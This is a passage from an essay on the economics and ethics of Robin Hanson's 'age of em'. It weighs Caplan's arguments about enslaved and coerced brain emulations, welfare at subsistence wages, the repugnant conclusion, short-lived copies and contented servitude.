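Now suppose coercion raises output by 10%. Each slave brings in 110 and costs 102, so owners make more copies. The extra work lowers prices until a slave brings in only 102. A free em does the same work without the 10% gain, so it earns about 92.7 and can't pay its upkeep of 100. Free ems would disappear from that line of work. If coercion instead lowered output by 1%, a slave would bring in 99 and cost 102, so slavery would disappear.

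Owners have much more to gain from slavery while wages are high. If a copied lawyer earns $100 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run, guarding it at the same 2% of upkeep adds 10 cents. Enslaving the lawyer is then profitable even if terror cuts its output by 94%. At subsistence wages the gain is much smaller, but a productivity difference of a few percent could determine whether nearly everyone in an occupation is free or enslaved.

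Whether threats of pain would make ems work better could differ from job to job. Hanson accepts that full control would probably be the most efficient arrangement in some em jobs if the law allowed it, and says that the em world is "big, with many corners". If 1% of a trillion ems worked as slaves in such jobs, there would be ten billion slaves.

### Docile slaves and frightened slaves

A slave docile enough to obey willingly wouldn't need to be tortured. Hanson replies that free ems would outcompete both rebellious slaves and overly meek ones. Subsistence wages strengthen his reply, because slaves with a disadvantage of even a few percent would lose out wherever the law allowed free ems.

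Caplan's best answer is that docility saves owners the cost of torture. This explains why owners would want docile ems, but it leaves owners little reason to hurt them. He could still claim that ems would be both docile and miserable if he distinguished obedience from effort. A meek worker may never rebel and still work slowly, and a threat might speed up that worker without provoking resistance. Most of the ems' misery would then come from fear, because owners would rarely have to carry out their threats.

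Caplan originally said that owners would make threats credible by enforcing them "without mercy". With ems, they might have to do so only once. A reader commenting on Hanson's slavery review suggested raising one em in a very harsh environment and then copying it. Every copy would remember the punishments, so the owner would never need to repeat them. The cost of punishing the original em would be close to nothing per copy if the owner made thousands of copies.

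Owners also hurt slaves for reasons other than output. *The Last Legally Beaten Servant in America* discusses whippings meant to establish racial subjugation separately from whippings meant to make slaves work. Docility would do little to protect an em from an owner who enjoyed domination, though with ems earning subsistence wages, that owner would lose money whenever cruelty reduced output.

Fear would be a particular problem for docile ems. Hanson found that psychologists treat docility as part of a trait called passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. If owners just copied the most submissive people, they might get workers who suffered badly from threats that nobody carried out. But neurotic people are also less productive on average, so a profit-seeking owner would look for people who are both obedient and calm, whom threats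 would frighten less.

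## Whether a life at subsistence would be worth living

Ems would still be poor even if they were all free and nobody threatened them. But a subsistence wage only limits what an em has left after paying its running costs, and doesn't determine how the em feels while it runs.

A human farmer whose income falls too low goes hungry and falls ill, whereas an em that can't pay its upkeep slows down or stops without going hungry. A commenter who was evidently Hanson wrote in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of a book on advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that "Having a low wage is just not like being a slave." Another participant answered that slaves in many societies had better housing than the free poor. Even if that's true, an owner can whip or sell a well-housed slave, which is another reason not to judge welfare by material comfort.

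Hanson's reminder that most humans and animals have lived near subsistence is therefore useful only if we know how good those lives were. Caplan's point about middle-class parents is not a much better test, because these parents compare their child's prospects with their own income, and a far poorer life can still contain more good than bad. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that he was informing readers, not reassuring them. Caplan called this a "motte-and-bailey", meaning that Hanson advocates the em world until someone objects and then claims only to be describing it. Caplan has a point, since Hanson counts lives worth living in the em world's favour at the end of his book.

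Caplan had once been much more cheerful about subsistence. In a 2009 post, *Good News About Subsistence*, he accepted, for "flesh-and-blood lives", Hanson's argument that population must eventually outgrow the economy if some people inherit a wish for large families. He thought this would take a very long time, and that "subsistence" would then mean that the average person could afford to raise only two children. They could still have wonderful entertainment, art and science, and anyone who gave up having a child could buy "a massive bundle of fun stuff".

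The point about cheap entertainment applies to ems too, but an em would not save money by forgoing copies, as a human can by forgoing children. A human subsistence wage has to cover years of food and care for the next generation, so a childless person has a lot left over. An em's wage has to cover only its own running cost, because a new copy starts work at once and pays for itself. If Hanson's guess of a 10% margin above that cost is right, ten hours of work would pay for one extra hour of running time. An enslaved em would get that hour only if its owner allowed it.

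### How poor people rate their lives

Max Roser's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2017) used Gallup polls from 2006 to 2008 to show that people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied with their standard of living. Roser concluded that nothing in the data supports a romantic view of living on very little. But the polls asked about living standards, and someone can be unhappy with theirs and still be glad to be alive.

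Surveys about life as a whole give a more positive picture of some people with very little money. Eric Galbraith and colleagues reported in 2024 that nearly 3,000 people in 19 small-scale societies rated their lives at 6.8 out of 10 on average, about as high as people in rich countries do. The blog post *Hunter-gatherer happiness* suggests that another high average, 5.83 on a seven-point scale, might reflect how people understood the survey. People in such societies may also have land, relatives nearby and control over their own time, none of which is counted in their cash income.

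None of these surveys shows where a life stops being worth living. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2026) came closer by asking nearly 20,000 internet users in seven countries to choose between a longer life and a richer one. Respondents imagined having a painless but fatal disease. A drug would give them extra years, but they would spend the rest of their lives in poverty. Someone who would live ten more years without the drug and twenty with it should take it only if a poor year is worth more than half as much to them as a year at their present income.

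The researchers estimated that people consider a lost year of life about as bad as 1.33 years in poverty. If an ordinary year is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0, a year in poverty is then worth 0.25. Hanson needs only a figure above zero, but the researchers' model assumes that poverty is never worse than death, so it could not have produced a negative one. They chose this assumption for policy reasons and accepted that some destitute people might seem worse off than dead. "Poverty" also meant different things to different respondents, from an income below $950 a year in Nigeria to one below $16,800 in the United States.

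This evidence suggests that most free ems would find their lives worth living. They would escape most of the hardships of human poverty, and firms would pick people who cope well with long hours. The evidence is almost useless for slaves under full control, because none of these surveys was designed to study people owned by someone else.

Ems' opinions of their own lives would also be hard to interpret. Some psychologists think people are unreliable judges of how well their lives are going. Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, argued that if this is true, many people may be poor judges of whether to create a child. A firm deciding whether to create ten thousand copies would be a worse judge, because it profits from choosing people who don't complain. Selecting docile people could therefore raise Hanson's count of lives worth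 living without improving anyone's life.

### Adding up trillions of lives

Even if we knew how good each em's life was, judging the em world would require a way to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare. Suppose a life with equal amounts of good and bad scores 0 and a very good human life scores 70. Ten billion people at 70 then sum to 700 billion, while ten trillion ems at 1 sum to ten trillion. The em world's total is about fourteen times higher, so the total view ranks it as better even though each em's life is barely worth living. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "the repugnant conclusion" to the claim that for any large population of excellent lives, some much larger population of barely good lives would be better.

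Ems give the conclusion practical importance because they could run on so little energy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagined that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. If each of those months had a welfare of 1 and the human's month had a welfare of 70, the same energy would produce a total welfare of 120 in the digital minds and 70 in the human.

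The same arithmetic counts against the em world if ems' lives are slightly bad. Ten trillion ems at −1 each sum to minus ten trillion. Their world would be better than one of ten billion people at 70 if ems averaged a little over 0.07, but worse than an empty one if they averaged just below zero. No survey can measure welfare precisely enough to distinguish those two averages.

Even if most ems were not slaves, as Hanson claims, their average welfare could still be negative. Suppose free ems have a welfare of +1 and tormented slaves −20. If the share of slaves is *s*, average welfare is 1 − 21*s*, which is negative when *s* exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If 10% of ems were slaves, Hanson's figure for the Roman Empire, the total welfare of ten trillion ems would be −11 trillion.

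The −20 is only an illustration, but there is some reason to expect torment to be further from zero than ordinary contentment. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and ems would inherit this from the people they are copied from.

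The break-even share also depends heavily on how good life is for free ems:

| Welfare of a free em | Welfare of a slave | Share of slaves at which the total is zero |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −5 | 16.7% |
| +1 | −20 | 4.8% |
| +5 | −20 | 20% |
| +20 | −20 | 50% |

Hanson's account of comfortable poverty matters because when free ems live well, and not just tolerably, total welfare can stay positive even if far more ems are enslaved.

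The average view ranks populations by welfare per person, so it ranks ten billion people at 70 above any number of ems at 1. On this view, adding ten trillion contented ems at 1 to ten billion humans at 70 makes the world worse, because the average falls to about 1.07, even though no human has lost anything. The view also has the ugly implication that if everyone lived at −20, creating more people at −10 would be an improvement. Switching to the average view would not change the 4.8% threshold, because the average is negative whenever the total is.

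Other views give suffering extra weight. If the slaves' suffering counts double, the break-even share falls to 1/41, or about 2.4%. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* argues that the repugnant conclusion doesn't involve weighing happiness against suffering, and considers a "very repugnant conclusion" more relevant, in which enough lives barely worth living make up for any number of hellish ones. The em world could be an example. If 4% of ten trillion ems were slaves at −20 and the rest were free at +1, the total would be 1.6 trillion, more than twice that of ten billion people at 70. But 400 billion ems would live in torment, roughly fifty times the number of people alive today.

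*The weight of suffering* (2022) presents an argument that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering beyond a certain depth. One of its premises is that adding good lives makes things worse if enough lives not worth living come with them. Someone who accepts this could not approve of the em world just because it contains trillions of happy ems. They would first need to know how many slaves there are and how badly their owners treat them.

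### Hanson's ratings

On 13 June 2016 Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is, the age of em as Hanson's book describes it, and an age of em in which humans go extinct within a year. Hanson took the first to mean that humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally, and gave it a 2. He gave reaching the em stage a 5, or a 4.9 if all biological humans were lost a year later. He stressed that he wrote the book as an expert on facts and that his values shouldn't affect anyone's view of its quality.

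Caplan was horrified, and wrote on Econlib the next day that human extinction would be "the worst thing that ever happened" and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified too if he saw robots kill everyone he knew.

Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the future as a whole has huge value. He added that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think a creature's moral value depends on which atoms it is made of.

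Hanson's first answer is consistent, but it gives little weight to people alive today. He counts the loss of all of them as one thirtieth of what he thinks the world gains by reaching the em stage. His second answer is weaker. Caplan's horror comes partly from his doubt that ems would be conscious, but a person could believe that ems are fully conscious and still care more about people who already exist.

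Hanson's 5 is also weaker evidence about em life than it seems. He was rating the entire future, including whatever follows the em era, and the reason he gave was a better chance of continuing further. He could have given the same rating even if he thought ems' lives were barely worth living.

### Copies that last a day

Population totals are harder to calculate when most lives last only hours. Shulman and Bostrom observe that an owner can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a newer one that earns more on the same hardware. They think this could produce enormous numbers of short lives and deaths, even compared with the number of minds running at any time.

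Suppose a year of em life is worth +1. If only experience counts, one em running all year produces the same total as 365 copies running for a day each. But if death is bad in itself, the copies' 365 deaths lower their total, which becomes negative if each death subtracts more than a day of life adds. Shulman and Bostrom add that minds that die young when they could have lived long might have a strong claim to resources to extend their lives.

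Hanson thinks ems would see deleting a copy as more like forgetting an afternoon than like dying. If that view is right, deleting copies may involve no deaths. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. The answer may also change over a copy's life, since deleting an em that has worked alone for a month erases far more than an afternoon.

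Short-lived copies could also be badly mistaken about how em lives usually go. Alexander imagined a firm that sends one em on holiday every day. Each morning it makes a thousand copies of that em, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully. If the day off is worth +10 and each copy's day of work is worth −0.1, the firm reduces total welfare by 90 every day, although every copy could sincerely report that its life has been wonderful.

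### Contented servants

An em might also enjoy its work because somebody selected it for that trait. Alexander conceded that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day. But he pointed out that *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment. He thinks people have complicated values beyond material security, and that they may defend those values even if they are "provincial and arbitrary".

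Hanson replied that Alexander seemed to see value only in leisure, while most of the people we admire today are workaholics. He couldn't believe that we would find no value in ems who are just as productive and absorbed in their work. This is a good answer to the charge that a life of work is empty, but a weaker answer to the worry about servitude, because admired workaholics can usually quit, and nobody created them so that they probably wouldn't want to.

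Hanson also asks readers to look at the em era from its residents' point of view before rejecting it, much as parents should study a child's life before disowning the child. That would help readers who object to unfamiliar customs. But if owners select residents for their willingness to serve, that selection partly explains the residents' approval.

Common ways of judging the future could also miss the problem, since a society of friendly, obedient slaves might rate well. In *Choices*, a chapter of his book, Hanson describes a 2013 study in which people judged imagined futures for 2050 mainly by how warm, honest and caring their inhabitants would be, and much less by freedom, pleasure or poverty.

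Philosophers disagree about whether willing servitude wrongs the servant. Steve Petersen argues that it could be permissible to build robots that want to do our chores. He reasons that a robot doing what it most wants can have a good life, and that nobody chooses their first desires. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object that a being with human moral standing should be able to appreciate its own worth and explore other values. Adam Bales argues that designing such beings to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

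Theories of welfare also disagree about how well off a contented servant would be. If welfare is getting what one wants, the servant is doing very well. Shulman and Bostrom note that on this theory someone could benefit digital minds with almost no resources by giving them easily satisfied wishes, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, but a wish to do one's job well would probably count as reasonable. If welfare also includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, a servant might enjoy its life and still lack much of what makes a life good.

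Most of the philosophical debate concerns minds designed to serve, while an unedited em inherits its love of work from the person who was scanned. The objection from autonomy is therefore weaker for ems than for designed servants, unless technicians change the ems' desires after the scan. But the original's consent may not protect the copy. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that people who don't identify with their copies might agree to copying with almost no assurances about how the copies would be treated. The copy would then remember agreeing to conditions that its original never expected to live under.
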